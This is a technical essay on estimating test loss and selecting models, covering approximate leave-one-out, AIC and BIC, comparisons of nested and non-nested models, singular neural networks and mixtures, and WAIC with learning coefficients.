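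Wang and colleagues' timing was for the LASSO, a regression with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This penalty sets many coefficients exactly to zero, where it has a kink and no second derivative. Wang and colleagues, like Rahnama Rad and Maleki, replace the kink with a smooth curve, derive the formula, and then take the limit as the curve approaches the original penalty. In that limit, only the nonzero coefficients determine the leverages, and the squared error is again r²/(1 − h)².

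The result assumes that zero coefficients stay zero when an example is left out, which is often false. In *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) study why the method still works. They prove that, when d is proportional to n, leaving out one example changes at most about √n coefficients from zero to nonzero or back, up to logarithmic factors. As n grows, this share of the coefficients shrinks to zero, and the ones that change are close to the threshold.

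### Accuracy when parameters grow with the data

If d grows in proportion to n, the average leverage in unpenalised regression doesn't shrink, and results for fixed d no longer apply. Rahnama Rad and Maleki proved that the difference between exact and approximate leave-one-out still tends to zero if the loss and penalty are smooth and the inputs are normally distributed. Their result allows more parameters than examples and doesn't require most of the true coefficients to be zero.

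Rates for penalties with kinks came later. Lin and colleagues calculate that the best earlier result of its kind, for regression with squared error, implied an error bound that shrinks like n^(−1/24), so halving it would take about 17 million times as much data. Their own bound is of order log^(3/2)(n)/√n. It holds even for noise so heavy-tailed that its fourth moment is infinite, and it covers the error from holding the zero coefficients at zero. They rely on Rahnama Rad and Maleki's analysis for the Newton step.

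*Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference I* (Bellec, 2025) avoids counting how many coefficients switch. Its sequel, *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference II* (Bellec, 2026), proves a bound of order 1/√n for every finite-valued, strongly convex penalty, with the proof checked in the language Lean. The loss must have a bounded derivative, which allows logistic loss but rules out squared error.

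All these rates assume normally distributed inputs. Those of Lin and colleagues and of Bellec also require a penalty that curves upwards everywhere, such as the LASSO penalty plus some weight decay. This curvature keeps the leverages away from 1, where the formula divides by almost zero. Stephenson (2019), in *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees*, finds that the accuracy of such approximations "dramatically deteriorates" in high dimensions, except for one that works when few coefficients matter. The lack of such curvature may explain this deterioration. Wang and colleagues also saw their estimates worsen at very small penalties, though those penalties were far from the best choice.

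The theorems compare the approximation with exact leave-one-out, not with the test loss. *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error using leave-one-out cross validation* (2020) shows that exact leave-one-out estimates the test loss well in high dimensions. Lin and colleagues note that the error of this estimate is generally of order 1/√n, so the approximation adds an error of about the same order or less.

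### Comparison with held-out data

K-fold cross-validation divides the examples into K equal parts and leaves out one part at a time, which takes K fits instead of n. As Bellec points out, 5-fold cross-validation estimates the error of a model trained on only four fifths of the data. Leave-one-out almost avoids this bias because each fit uses all but one of the examples.

The second-order theory gives the size of this bias for fixed d. A model fitted to m examples has an expected test loss of about L(θ*) + Tr(H⁻¹C)/(2m). Training on n(K − 1)/K examples instead of n raises this loss by 1/(2(K − 1)) of the optimism, which is one eighth for five folds and one eighteenth for ten.

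With many parameters the bias can be far larger. In unpenalised linear regression with 150 coefficients, 250 examples, normal inputs and a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error on new examples is 2.52. Leave-one-out cross-validation averages 2.53, ten-fold 3.03 and five-fold 4.06, while the plug-in trace correction gives only about 0.9. Rahnama Rad and Maleki found the same order among the cross-validation methods in a LASSO simulation with 1,000 coefficients and 250 examples. Their curves average 500 simulated datasets, so they are evidence about bias but not about how much an estimate varies between datasets.

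Using a single held-out set requires the fewest assumptions. The average loss on that set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on new data for the model trained on the other examples, whatever the model or training method. But if an analyst holds out a fifth of the data and then refits the model to all the data, the estimate has the same upward bias as five-fold cross-validation.

| Method | Fits | Extra work | Examples behind the model it scores | Requirements beyond independent examples |
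|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace correction | 1 | one d × d inverse | n | smooth loss, completed fit, invertible H, small leverages |
| Approximate leave-one-out | 1 | about the same, for linear predictions | n − 1 | as above, but leverages need only stay away from 1 |
| Exact leave-one-out | n | none | n − 1 | refits that behave like the original fit |
| K-fold | K | none | n(K − 1)/K | as for exact leave-one-out |
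| Held-out set | 1, or 2 with a refit | none | n minus the held-out examples | none |

Refitting also accounts for parts of the training procedure that the formulas ignore. If the analyst always stops the optimiser halfway, or chooses the penalty again for each fit, the leave-one-out loss includes the effect of doing so.

None of these methods automatically handles dependent examples. If every record appears twice, leaving out one record still leaves its copy in the training set. Leave-one-out therefore estimates only about half the true optimism in the earlier example of copied records, as the trace formula did. K-fold cross-validation and a held-out set can avoid this error only if the analyst keeps both copies on the same side of every split.

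## How much the estimate varies and which comparisons it supports

The correction removes an average error of Tr(H⁻¹C)/n. The corrected loss from any single training set still contains the chance difference of order 1/√n, which the derivation dropped because its mean is zero.

Suppose a correct model has 50 parameters, n is 10,000 and the loss varies between examples with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The correction is 50/10,000 = 0.005, while the standard error of the training loss is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The corrected loss is a weak estimate of the model's test loss, because its typical error is twice the correction. At n = 2,500 the correction and the standard error are equal, and with fewer examples the correction exceeds the standard error. At n = 500 the correction is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.045.

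In *The Overfitting Principles Supporting AIC*, Findley (1993) concludes from this variation that AIC estimates a fitted model's expected log-likelihood only on average.

Burnham and Anderson (2002) simulated this variation with 10,000 samples from a regression with ten coefficients. At n = 500, the middle 80 per cent of the −2 log-likelihood values spanned 81 units. They consider this range compatible with their rule of thumb that a model whose AIC is more than 10 above the lowest has essentially no support. Their reason is that analysts compare models on the same data, so the variation of a single AIC value between samples is irrelevant to the comparison.

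### What cancels in a difference

Subtracting one model's corrected loss from another's removes whatever variation they share. A sample with many unusual points raises the loss of every reasonable model. The remaining noise depends on how differently the models treat the same example. Let ω be the standard deviation, across examples, of

ℓ₁(θ₁*, x) − ℓ₂(θ₂*, x)

where each model has its own best parameter. In *Estimating a difference of Kullback-Leibler risks using a normalized difference of AIC* (Commenges, Sayyareh and colleagues, 2008), the difference in corrected loss has an approximately normal error with standard deviation ω/√n, provided that the two best distributions are not identical.

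For the Laplace data from earlier, the best normal model has an expected loss 0.072 nats higher than the best Laplace model. The per-example loss has a standard deviation of 1.12 nats under the normal model and 1 under the Laplace model, but the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation, ω, of 0.5. With 100 examples, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.05, so the true difference is about one and a half standard errors. With 1,000 examples, the true difference is about four and a half standard errors.

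The variation cancels only if both losses refer to the same examples and the same outcome. Burnham and Anderson warn against comparing a model of 140 observations with one fitted after deleting seven outliers, or a model of y with a model of log y. The density of y is the density of log y divided by y, so the log y model needs the average of log y added to its loss. For values of y around 1,000, omitting this term would make that model look better by about 6.9 nats per example.

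### The dispute over nested models

Two models are nested if the smaller is a special case of the larger, as when a regression leaves out one of the larger model's predictors. Murata and colleagues hold that criteria such as AIC and NIC work only for nested models. They write the test loss of a fitted model as

test loss = training loss + U/√n + trace term/n

where U is random with mean zero. Murata and colleagues argue that U is the same for all models in a nested series, so it cancels when an analyst compares them. It differs between, say, a multilayer perceptron and a radial basis function network (two designs of neural network), and then it outweighs the correction. They credit Takeuchi with this point and add that specialists know it but many users of AIC do not.

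Their appendix makes a weaker claim. U is exactly the same for both models if they have the same best distribution, and approximately the same if the smaller model is nearly adequate. If the smaller model is poor, U differs, but the difference in expected loss is then so large that U doesn't matter.

Suppose the larger model is correct and the smaller one omits a weak effect, which raises its expected loss by Δ. Then ω², the variance of the per-example difference in loss, is approximately 2Δ, so the noise shrinks as Δ does. For Δ = 0.001 and n = 10,000, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.00045. If the extra parameter is useless, Δ and ω are both zero, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.71/n, or 0.00007 nats, compared with a penalty of 0.0001 for the parameter.

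Non-nested models have no such link between ω and Δ. Suppose an outcome is y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + noise, where the inputs and the noise are independent and normal with variance 1. One model predicts y from x₁ alone and the other from x₂ alone. The models are equally good and have the same number of parameters. Each correctly describes how y depends on its own input, so AIC's correction is right for both. But ω is 0.6, so the difference between their AIC values has a standard deviation of about 12 at n = 100 and 120 at n = 10,000. At n = 10,000, the two values differ by more than 10 in 93 per cent of samples.

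Burnham and Anderson nevertheless count validity for non-nested models as a substantial advantage of AIC over likelihood ratio tests, whose standard form requires nesting. The derivation partly supports them, because it treats each model separately, so each corrected loss is approximately unbiased and so is the difference between any two. If one model is better, the true gap between their losses stays fixed as n grows, while the noise shrinks like 1/√n. Findley (1988), in *Comparing Not Necessarily Nested Models with the Minimum AIC*, shows that for regression models AIC then chooses the better one with probability approaching 1.

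So Burnham and Anderson are right about bias, and Murata and colleagues about noise. Burnham and Anderson allow that their guideline values "may be somewhat larger" for non-nested models, but in the example with two inputs the necessary threshold grows like √n. The statistician Brian Ripley wrote in *Nested AIC* (2006), a post to a mailing list for users of the software R, that sampling error can make AIC comparisons meaningless unless the differences are large, and that what counts as large grows with n.

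Ripley had earlier listed nesting among AIC's crucial assumptions, citing Akaike's 1973 paper. Bolker looked up the passage for a question-and-answer site and found that it discusses nested models, but could not see how it supports Ripley's claim.

Findley's 1993 paper shows that the large noise cancels whenever two models have the same best distribution, whether or not they are nested. Two regressions that both contain all the real predictors, plus different useless ones, meet this condition. The remaining noise, of order 1/n, is larger for such non-nested models than for nested ones. In Findley's simulations, the larger model has one more parameter than the smaller. AIC picks the smaller with probability 0.84 if the models are nested, 0.74 if the smaller has one useless parameter that the larger lacks, and 0.59 if it has six.

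Held-out data would not solve the problem of comparing non-nested models. The difference between two models' losses on m held-out examples has a standard error of about ω/√m, which is larger than ω/√n when m < n.

### Putting an interval on the difference

Commenges and colleagues propose estimating ω from the per-example losses of the two fitted models and reporting the difference in corrected loss with an interval of ±1.96 ω̂/√n. They call a difference of 0.0001 nats negligible, 0.001 small, 0.01 moderate and 0.1 large. These labels come from a simple case in which the true probability of an event is one half, and divergences of those sizes correspond to relative errors of 1.4, 4.5, 14 and 44 per cent in the model's probability.

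Burnham and Anderson reproduce a comparison by Lindsey and Jones that shows why an interval is useful. It uses white blood cell counts from 40 patients, half of them in remission from Hodgkin's disease. With separate means for the two groups, the AIC values are 586.0 for a negative binomial distribution, 588.6 for a log-normal, 606.4 for a normal and 10,294 for a Poisson. The Poisson model is worse than the negative binomial by about 121 nats per patient, so sampling error is not a concern. The log-normal model is worse by 0.03 nats per patient, which would exceed two standard errors only if ω were below about 0.1.

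Thomas Lumley, to whom Ripley was replying, objects in general to comparing a Poisson likelihood with a normal one, because the first is a probability and the second is a density. The difference matters little for counts that range over hundreds, because the normal density at a whole number nearly equals the normal probability of the unit interval around it.

The normal interval fails for nested models that are nearly equivalent. Shimodaira (1997), in *Assessing the Error Probability of the Model Selection Test*, studied Linhart's test, which compares an AIC difference with its estimated standard error. When the candidates were equally good, the test kept to its nominal error rate in most situations, but for nested models it often wrongly declared the smaller one significantly better. This happens because the estimated ω can be almost zero by chance while the difference in penalties stays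 fixed. Suppose the models differ by one parameter whose true value is one standard error from zero, the break-even point found earlier. In large samples, a one-sided 5 per cent test then favours the smaller model about 25 per cent of the time. For nested pairs, Commenges and colleagues use a non-central chi-squared distribution instead.

### When the sample is misleading

Even if the shared noise cancels completely, the correction takes the same value for a lucky sample as for an unlucky one. Consider log loss and a correct model, and let

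X = n δᵀHδ

where δ is again the error of the fitted parameter. For large n, X has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, so its mean is d. The derivation showed that the same quantity, X/(2n), is both the amount by which θ̂ beats θ* on the training examples and the amount by which it does worse on new ones. Measured from the loss of θ* in each case,

true excess loss = X/(2n)

estimated excess loss = d/n − X/(2n) = (d − X/2)/n

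The true excess and its estimate both average d/(2n), but they always add up to d/n, so the estimate is lowest when the fitted model is worst. Findley writes that the log-likelihood and the expected log-likelihood "behave oppositely". For example, with d = 10, a sample with X = 16 has a true excess of 8/n and an estimate of 2/n, while a sample with X = 4 has a true excess of 2/n and an estimate of 8/n.

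An analyst who knew the training loss of θ* would do better to ignore X and always guess 5/n, because that guess has a typical error of 2.2/n, compared with 4.5/n for the criterion.

If the model is misspecified, the sum is Tr(H⁻¹C)/n instead of d/n, and the two losses still move in opposite directions. Estimating the trace adds the noise described earlier and does not give the value of X. Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same weakness when d is fixed and n is large, because it agrees with the trace correction to this order.

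### Accepting a useless parameter

Suppose a small model is correct and a larger one adds k useless parameters. Fitting them lowers the training loss by Y/(2n), where Y is chi-squared with k degrees of freedom, and raises the test loss by the same amount. The larger model therefore has a higher test loss in every sample. AIC prefers it when Y exceeds 2k, so AIC makes this error in the samples where the extra parameters raise the test loss most.

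For one useless parameter, the probability that Y exceeds 2 is 0.157, which explains the 16 per cent found earlier for AIC and for leave-one-out. This probability does not fall as n grows, but the resulting increase in test loss does. The increase averages 1.8/n over the samples where AIC accepts the parameter and 0.29/n over all samples. Always including the parameter would raise the test loss by 0.5/n on average.

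AIC selects useless parameters less often when several are added together. Burnham and Anderson give the probability as 0.092 for four parameters, 0.042 for eight and 0.005 for twenty. AIC is thus more lenient than a 5 per cent significance test for up to seven extra parameters and stricter for eight or more.

AIC can also leave out a parameter that is worth including. Hjort calculates that AIC keeps the narrow model in 65 per cent of samples at the break-even point of one standard error. Just beyond that point, the wider model is slightly better on average, but AIC still usually rejects it.

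### The lowest score among many

An analyst who compares many models and reports the lowest corrected loss also selects for luck. Suppose the base model is correct and each of 20 candidates adds one useless predictor, independent of the others. At least one candidate has a lower corrected loss than the base model in 97 per cent of samples. In the median sample, the best-scoring candidate has Y = 4.5. Its corrected loss is 1.25/n lower than the base model's, but its test loss is 2.25/n higher.

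With 1,000 such candidates, the median winner has Y = 11.5 and an AIC 9.5 below that of the correct model. The correct model would then have almost no support under Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb. They acknowledge that the rule may fail when there are thousands of candidates.

For non-nested models the bias is of order 1/√n. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and their scores have independent errors of 0.004 nats, apart from the noise they share. The lowest score is then too low by about 0.006 nats on average, more than the correction of 0.005 in the example with 50 parameters. With 100 candidates it is too low by 0.010.

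Burnham and Anderson expect this bias to be small for closely matched models, especially when there are few candidates. They reason that AIC values from the same data are strongly correlated, so most of the bias cancels when they are subtracted. Subtraction does remove the shared noise, but the bias in these examples comes from the noise that is not shared. They are much more concerned about searching all 1,024 subsets of ten variables, where they regard overfitting as almost certain with 1,000 examples or fewer.

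The penalty on each model does not correct for the bias from selecting the model with the best score. To estimate the selected model's test loss without this bias, an analyst must either use examples that played no part in the selection or repeat the whole model search within each fold of a cross-validation.

### Prediction and the true model

Whether AIC's 16 per cent chance of including a useless parameter is a fault depends on the purpose of the analysis. AIC is designed to achieve a low test loss. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, suits an analyst who believes that one of the candidates is true and wants to find it. On the scale used here, its penalty is d log(n)/(2n), which exceeds AIC's from n = 8 upwards. The course notes *Criteria for model selection* call a method consistent if its probability of selecting the true model approaches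 1 as n grows. BIC is consistent because its penalty eventually exceeds any gain from useless parameters, as Lauritzen explains in *Model comparison and selection*. The probability that BIC includes a single useless parameter is 0.032 at n = 100 and 0.002 at n = 10,000. However, BIC also misses weak effects. If a parameter's true value is two standard errors from zero, including it lowers the expected test loss by 1.5/n, but at n = 10,000 BIC includes it in only 15 per cent of samples, compared with 72 per cent for AIC. When the models are wrong, having fewer parameters does not guarantee better predictions either. Findley constructs a time series for which a model with two useless parameters predicts better than another with one, although BIC almost always chooses the smaller model when n is large.

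## Models whose parameters the data cannot identify

The trace correction needs a unique best parameter θ* and an invertible Hessian H. Singular models lack at least one of these. A neural network or mixture model typically becomes singular when it has one more component than the data require, and analysts often use an information criterion to detect that extra component.

### A hidden unit with nothing to fit

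The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit,

f(x) = a·tanh(bx)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The parameter b sets its steepness and a its height. Suppose the inputs are standard normal, the outcomes are pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is ½(y − f(x))². The true function is then zero, and the network matches it exactly when a = 0, whatever the value of b. (It also does so when b = 0, whatever the value of a.)

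At a = 0 and b = 1, the expected loss has a curvature of 0.39 in the direction of a and none in the direction of b, so H has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. As n grows, the fitted a shrinks towards zero, but the fitted b does not converge. For a fixed b, the best a is an ordinary regression coefficient and is approximately normal. But fitting also selects the b at which the curve best matches the noise, which tends to move the fitted a away from zero. The fitted pair (a, b) is therefore not normally distributed, even in large samples.

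Searching over b also changes the optimism. For a fixed b, fitting a lowers the total squared error by W(b)², where W(b) is approximately standard normal, so the average drop is 1. When b is also searched, the drop is the largest W(b)² over all b. Because a only rescales the curve, the total squared error on new outcomes at the same inputs rises by the same amount. The loss is half the squared error, so the training advantage and the shortfall each contribute half of this maximum to the optimism, and the effective number of parameters is the average of the largest W(b)².

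For this unit, the average is between 1.4 and 1.7, so AIC's count of 2 is slightly too large. The search covers only a narrow range of shapes. As b increases from zero, the curve changes from a straight line to a step at zero, and those two extremes have a correlation of 0.80.

Rynkiewicz (2013), in *Asymptotics for regression models under loss of identifiability*, proves that the drop in total squared error converges to σ² times the maximum of a squared Gaussian process, which has one value for each direction in which the fitted function can move away from the true one. This holds if the set of directions is not too rich, which Rynkiewicz verifies for networks with redundant hidden units and bounded parameters. The drop then doesn't keep growing with n, but its average need not equal d.

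### Redundant units and mixtures

Most networks also give each hidden unit a bias, the constant c in a·tanh(bx + c). The fitted curve can then have a step anywhere along the input range, which gives it many more ways to match the noise.

Murata and colleagues report that in 1993 Hagiwara, Toda and Usui questioned the use of AIC for multilayer networks. They pointed out that a network reduces to a smaller one when two hidden units have the same incoming weights, or when a unit's outgoing weight is zero. In both cases the matrices in the trace term become singular.

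The consequence is clearest with bell-shaped units, because one can narrow until it covers a single training point. The unit then fits that point perfectly and lowers the total squared error by the square of the point's noise. With a noise variance of 1, the largest squared noise averages about 8 for n = 100, 12 for n = 1,000 and 16 for n = 10,000. The unit has three parameters (height, centre and width), so AIC assumes an average drop of 3 and accepts the unit if the drop exceeds 6. AIC accepts a useless unit in at least 76 per cent of samples of 100 and in almost every sample of 1,000. For an ordinary useless parameter, the rate is 16 per cent at any sample size.

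Hagiwara, Hayasaka and colleagues (2001), in *Upper bound of the expected training error of neural network regression*, prove a rate for pure Gaussian noise. With k bell-shaped units, the expected mean squared training error is at most

σ² − 2kσ² log(n)/n

while NIC assumes σ² − dσ²/n. For sigmoidal (S-shaped) units the bound also lies below σ² by an amount of order log(n)/n, provided that there are more than two units.

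Hagiwara (2002), in *On the Problem in Model Selection of Neural Network Regression*, adds that the expected test error is higher than in regular models. That result is for fixed-input error. A spike over one training input increases the error on new outcomes at that input, but it rarely affects a newly drawn input. In the example with 1,000 points, the optimism of such a spike is about 12/n at the training inputs and 6/n at new inputs, compared with AIC's 3/n. At new inputs, nearly all of the optimism comes from the training advantage, so the two halves of the correction are also unequal.

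Fukumizu (2003), in *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks*, studies networks of tanh units with biases and a single input. The likelihood ratio here is the total log loss of the true distribution on the training examples minus that of the fitted model. In a regular, correct model, it averages d/2 for large n. Fukumizu proves that if the network has at least one redundant unit, the ratio exceeds any fixed number with probability approaching 1 as n grows.

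The proof uses step functions whose jumps move towards the edge of the input range. Each new step covers so few inputs that its correlation with the noise is nearly independent of those of the earlier steps. Fitting can select from as many such steps as the sample allows, and the maximum of m independent standard normal values grows like √(2 log m).

If the true function is constant, for example, a tanh unit adds three parameters, so AIC's penalty for it is 3 nats. The log-likelihood ratio eventually exceeds that, so AIC accepts the useless unit with probability approaching 1. But the theorem gives no rate for a single redundant tanh unit, and the ratio may grow very slowly. For a single unit with a sharp step and a true function of zero, Hayasaka and colleagues found that it grows on the order of log log n, which rises only from 1.5 at n = 100 to 2.6 at n = 1,000,000.

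Two redundant units permit faster growth because their difference forms a bump. Fukumizu divides part of the input range into intervals, whose number grows like a small power of n, and places a bump over each. The bumps hardly overlap, so the largest squared match with the noise is of order log n. A bell-shaped unit forms such a bump by itself, so one is enough for the rate of Hagiwara and colleagues.

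Mixtures behave like the single step. Suppose the data are standard normal, and the model adds a second normal component with mean μ and weight w. At w = 0 every μ fits equally well, and a large μ lets the extra component cover just a few extreme points. Hartigan showed in 1985 that the likelihood ratio is unbounded and conjectured that it grows at order log log n. Bickel and Chernoff, and Liu and Shao, later established this rate.

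| Model | Truth | Reduction in total log loss | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| k bell-shaped units | zero function | expected value at least k log n | Hagiwara and colleagues |
| tanh units, at least one redundant | smaller network | exceeds any fixed number with probability approaching 1 | Fukumizu |
| tanh units, at least two redundant | smaller network | at least δ log n for some δ > 0, with a probability that stays above zero | Fukumizu |
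| one step unit | zero function | order log log n | Hayasaka and colleagues |
| two normal components | one component | order log log n | Bickel and Chernoff; Liu and Shao |
| redundant units, bounded parameters | smaller network | converges to a limiting distribution | Rynkiewicz |

Unlimited growth requires steps or bumps that become ever sharper, so the last row doesn't contradict the others. Bounding the weights prevents this growth, and in practice weight decay or a short training run may too. If the bound is loose, the limit can still be far above d/2. All these theorems fix the number of units while n grows, so they don't settle whether very wide networks behave regularly.

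A large likelihood ratio also does not prove that AIC chooses badly. In *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) study a simple family of Gaussian mixtures, measuring error by the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions. A criterion like AIC attains the best possible order of worst-case error, whereas any consistent criterion, such as BIC, does worse by a factor that grows without limit.

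### Whether the trace has a useful limit

In reply to Hagiwara, Toda and Usui, Murata and colleagues said they expect the trace to have a limiting value at such points. They give no proof that this value can serve as the effective number of parameters.

To test this on the hidden unit, suppose the true function is a·tanh(bx) with a small but nonzero a. The model is then correct and regular, so H = C and the trace is 2. It stays at 2 as a approaches zero, so the limit exists and equals d. But at a = 0 the effective number of parameters is between 1.4 and 1.7. If the unit also has a bias, the limit is 3, but the likelihood ratio at a = 0 grows without bound.

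The limit of the trace as a goes to zero gives the wrong number because it takes n to infinity first, and the order matters. For any fixed nonzero a, the trace is right once n is large enough, but the required n grows without bound as a shrinks. With a = 0.05 and b = 1, the unit is only about one standard error from zero at n = 1,000, so the fit still searches over b almost as if the unit were absent. A sample of fixed size therefore behaves near a singularity much as it would at the singularity, and the limit of the regular model's trace doesn't describe it. Fukumizu concludes in an abstract in *Information geometry and its applications* that the degrees of freedom around a singularity can be infinite.

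### Break-points in regression

A model can also have a unique best parameter and still violate the smoothness assumption. Segmented regression, for example, fits separate lines to separate ranges of the input and estimates the break-points between them. *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (Nakajima and Ninomiya, 2025) derives AIC for this model. A break-point where the regression function jumps adds 3 to the effective number of parameters, while an ordinary coefficient adds 1. AIC doubles these counts, so the penalties are 6 and 2.

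Suppose the function jumps by Δ at the true break, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Moving the fitted break one data point further from the true break assigns that point to the wrong segment. This changes the log-likelihood by a random amount with mean −Δ²/2 and variance Δ². The log-likelihood is therefore a random walk that drifts downward on either side of the true break, and the fitted break is where the walk is highest.

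For small jumps, the random walk approaches a Brownian motion with drift. Its maximum on each side of the true break then has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The training advantage is the larger of these two independent maxima, which averages 3/2. The estimated break, where the walk is highest, lies on average 3/Δ² data points from the true one, and each misassigned point adds Δ²/2 to the loss on new data, so the average shortfall is also 3/2. If the jump is half a standard deviation, for example, the break is misplaced by 12 points on average, each adding 0.125 nats. An ordinary coefficient contributes only ½ to the training advantage and ½ to the shortfall.

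If the function has a kink but no jump, the ordinary penalty applies. The break is then the point where two lines cross, so their coefficients determine it and its estimate is approximately normal. The two lines have two coefficients each, so the effective number of parameters is 4, and the break adds nothing to it.

Nakajima and Ninomiya also compared these penalties with the real optimism in simulations with 100 to 300 examples and several sizes of change. The table gives n times the optimism, with the range across their settings.

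| Breaks | Jumps: parameter count | Jumps: derived penalty | Jumps: simulated | Kinks: derived penalty | Kinks: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 6.8–8.3 | 4 | 4.1–4.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 13.7–15.1 | 6 | 5.9–6.3 |
| 3 | 11 | 17 | 20.0–22.9 | 8 | 7.5–8.3 |
| 4 | 14 | 22 | 25.1–29.5 | 10 | 8.7–9.7 |

The parameter count greatly underestimates the optimism of models with jumps. With four jumps, the real optimism is about twice the count. The derived penalty is much closer, but when a small sample contains several jumps, it is still too low by up to a third of its value.

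The value of 3 holds for jumps that shrink slowly as n grows, so that they stay detectable but hard to locate. For a large fixed jump, the penalty depends on the distribution of the random walk. More importantly, the derivation assumes that the break exists. If it does not, every position fits equally well, and searching for one jump is essentially the step-unit problem. The likelihood ratio then grows like log log n, so no constant penalty is correct.

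This matters when the criterion is used to choose the number of breaks. In one simulation with 200 examples and a single jump of 1.6 standard deviations, the derived criterion selected one break in 77 per cent of samples and too many in 23 per cent. AIC with the plain count selected one break in only 32 per cent of samples, and BIC in 90 per cent. The average divergence from the truth was 27 per cent lower with the derived criterion than with the plain count, and about the same as with BIC.

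### Averaging over a posterior

Sumio Watanabe's alternative predicts a new example by averaging q_θ(x) over the Bayesian posterior distribution of the parameters, instead of choosing one θ̂. The posterior is the prior distribution multiplied by the likelihood and normalized, so it gives more weight to parameters that fit the data well. In the hidden-unit example, the prediction averages over values of b rather than using the one that best matches the noise.

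Watanabe estimates the gap for this prediction by the functional variance, which adds up how much each example's log-likelihood varies over the posterior:

V = Σ Var[log q_θ(xᵢ)], with θ drawn from the posterior

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), on the scale used here, is

WAIC = training loss of the averaged prediction + V/n

In a regular model, V is close to the trace term. For large n, the posterior is approximately normal with covariance H⁻¹/n, and log q_θ(xᵢ) is nearly linear in θ where the posterior is concentrated, so its posterior variance is about ∇ℓᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ/n. Summing over all examples gives about Tr(H⁻¹C). But the definition of V contains no inverse matrix, so an analyst can compute it even when H is singular or there are more parameters than examples.

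Watanabe proved that the expected value of WAIC equals the expected test loss of the averaged prediction, up to an error that shrinks faster than 1/n. The theorem covers singular models and does not require the model to be correct. His conditions include a bounded parameter set, a log-likelihood that is an analytic function of the parameters, and a single best distribution, which more than one parameter value may produce.

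He also found how large the expected test loss is. Relative to the best distribution in the family, the averaged prediction has an expected excess loss of about

λ/n

where λ is the learning coefficient. As *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes, Watanabe based this theory on algebraic geometry. The coefficient measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks. If the prior probability of an excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ for small ε, apart from powers of log(1/ε), then λ is the learning coefficient. In a regular model the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a radius proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2. In a singular model λ can be smaller.

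Near a = 0 and b = 0, the excess loss of the hidden unit is approximately ½a²b². To simplify, suppose the excess loss is a²b², with a and b spread evenly between −1 and 1. The probability of an excess loss below 0.0001 is then 5.6 per cent, compared with 0.008 per cent for a regular loss of a² + b². The hidden unit has a learning coefficient λ of ½, instead of the d/2 = 1 of a regular model with two parameters, so the Bayesian excess loss is about 0.5/n. Maximum likelihood gives between 0.7/n and 0.85/n. Adding a bias gives the model a third parameter but leaves λ at ½. The extra parameter gives maximum likelihood more ways to fit the noise, but in the Bayesian average it mostly adds more parameter values that produce the zero function.

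The size of λ is different from the correction V/n. In a regular but misspecified model, λ remains d/2 while V follows the trace. Suppose an analyst fits a unit-variance normal model with a flat prior to 100 values with variance 4. The correction is about 0.04 for both the fitted mean and the averaged prediction. The expected excess loss, however, is 0.02 for the fitted mean and 0.005 for the averaged prediction, whose variance is slightly above 1.

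WAIC therefore estimates the loss of the Bayesian average, not that of one fitted θ̂. The difference is small in this regular example but can be large in a singular model, because maximum likelihood may select a narrow peak in the likelihood that would get little weight in the average. An analyst who trains and uses a single network can't take WAIC as an estimate of its test loss.

The learning coefficient λ also appears in the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model and prior together assign to the data. For large n, the free energy contains a term λ log n, where BIC has (d/2) log n. Drton and Plummer built a singular version of BIC on this result. Nguyen and Nguyen repeat a warning that this version is hard to implement faithfully, because λ depends on the unknown true distribution and computing the criterion requires solving a system of nonlinear equations.

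The expected test loss of the averaged prediction equals the average increase in free energy when one example is added, and adding one example raises λ log n by about λ/n. A bound on the free energy is therefore informative about test loss. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) proves that the free energy stays bounded when a network has more layers than the true function requires. The proof needs a separate argument because the network uses the ReLU activation function, which is not analytic: it is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones, with a kink between them.

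### Measuring the local learning coefficient

The learning coefficient describes the best parameters of the whole model, but training usually finds only a local minimum. Lau and colleagues (2025) therefore defined a local learning coefficient. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the definition uses the same volume of nearly optimal parameters, but only within a small ball around one minimum. Unlike curvature alone, this coefficient doesn't change under a smooth, invertible change of parameters.

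Lau and colleagues also proposed an estimator. It samples parameters θ near the trained θ̂, with a density proportional to exp(−nβL̂(θ)) times a factor that keeps them close to θ̂, where L̂(θ) is again the average training loss at θ. With β = 1/log n, the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L̂(θ) over the samples − L̂(θ̂))

In a regular model each curved direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is d/2. A flat direction adds less, because moving along it raises the loss little or not at all. Large networks have too many parameters for exact sampling, so the usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to the steps of stochastic gradient descent.

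The sampler is the weak point. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that no theorem guarantees that SGLD converges in this use, although it has worked well in experiments. Without known values of λ for comparison, it can also be hard to tell whether the samples have converged, and tuning the sampler can take a lot of computation. Exact values are available for some models, including deep linear networks and certain mixtures, and the paper adds an algebraic way to compute them for models with two parameters. The hidden unit without a bias has two parameters and an exact λ of ½, so it could serve as a small test of a sampler.

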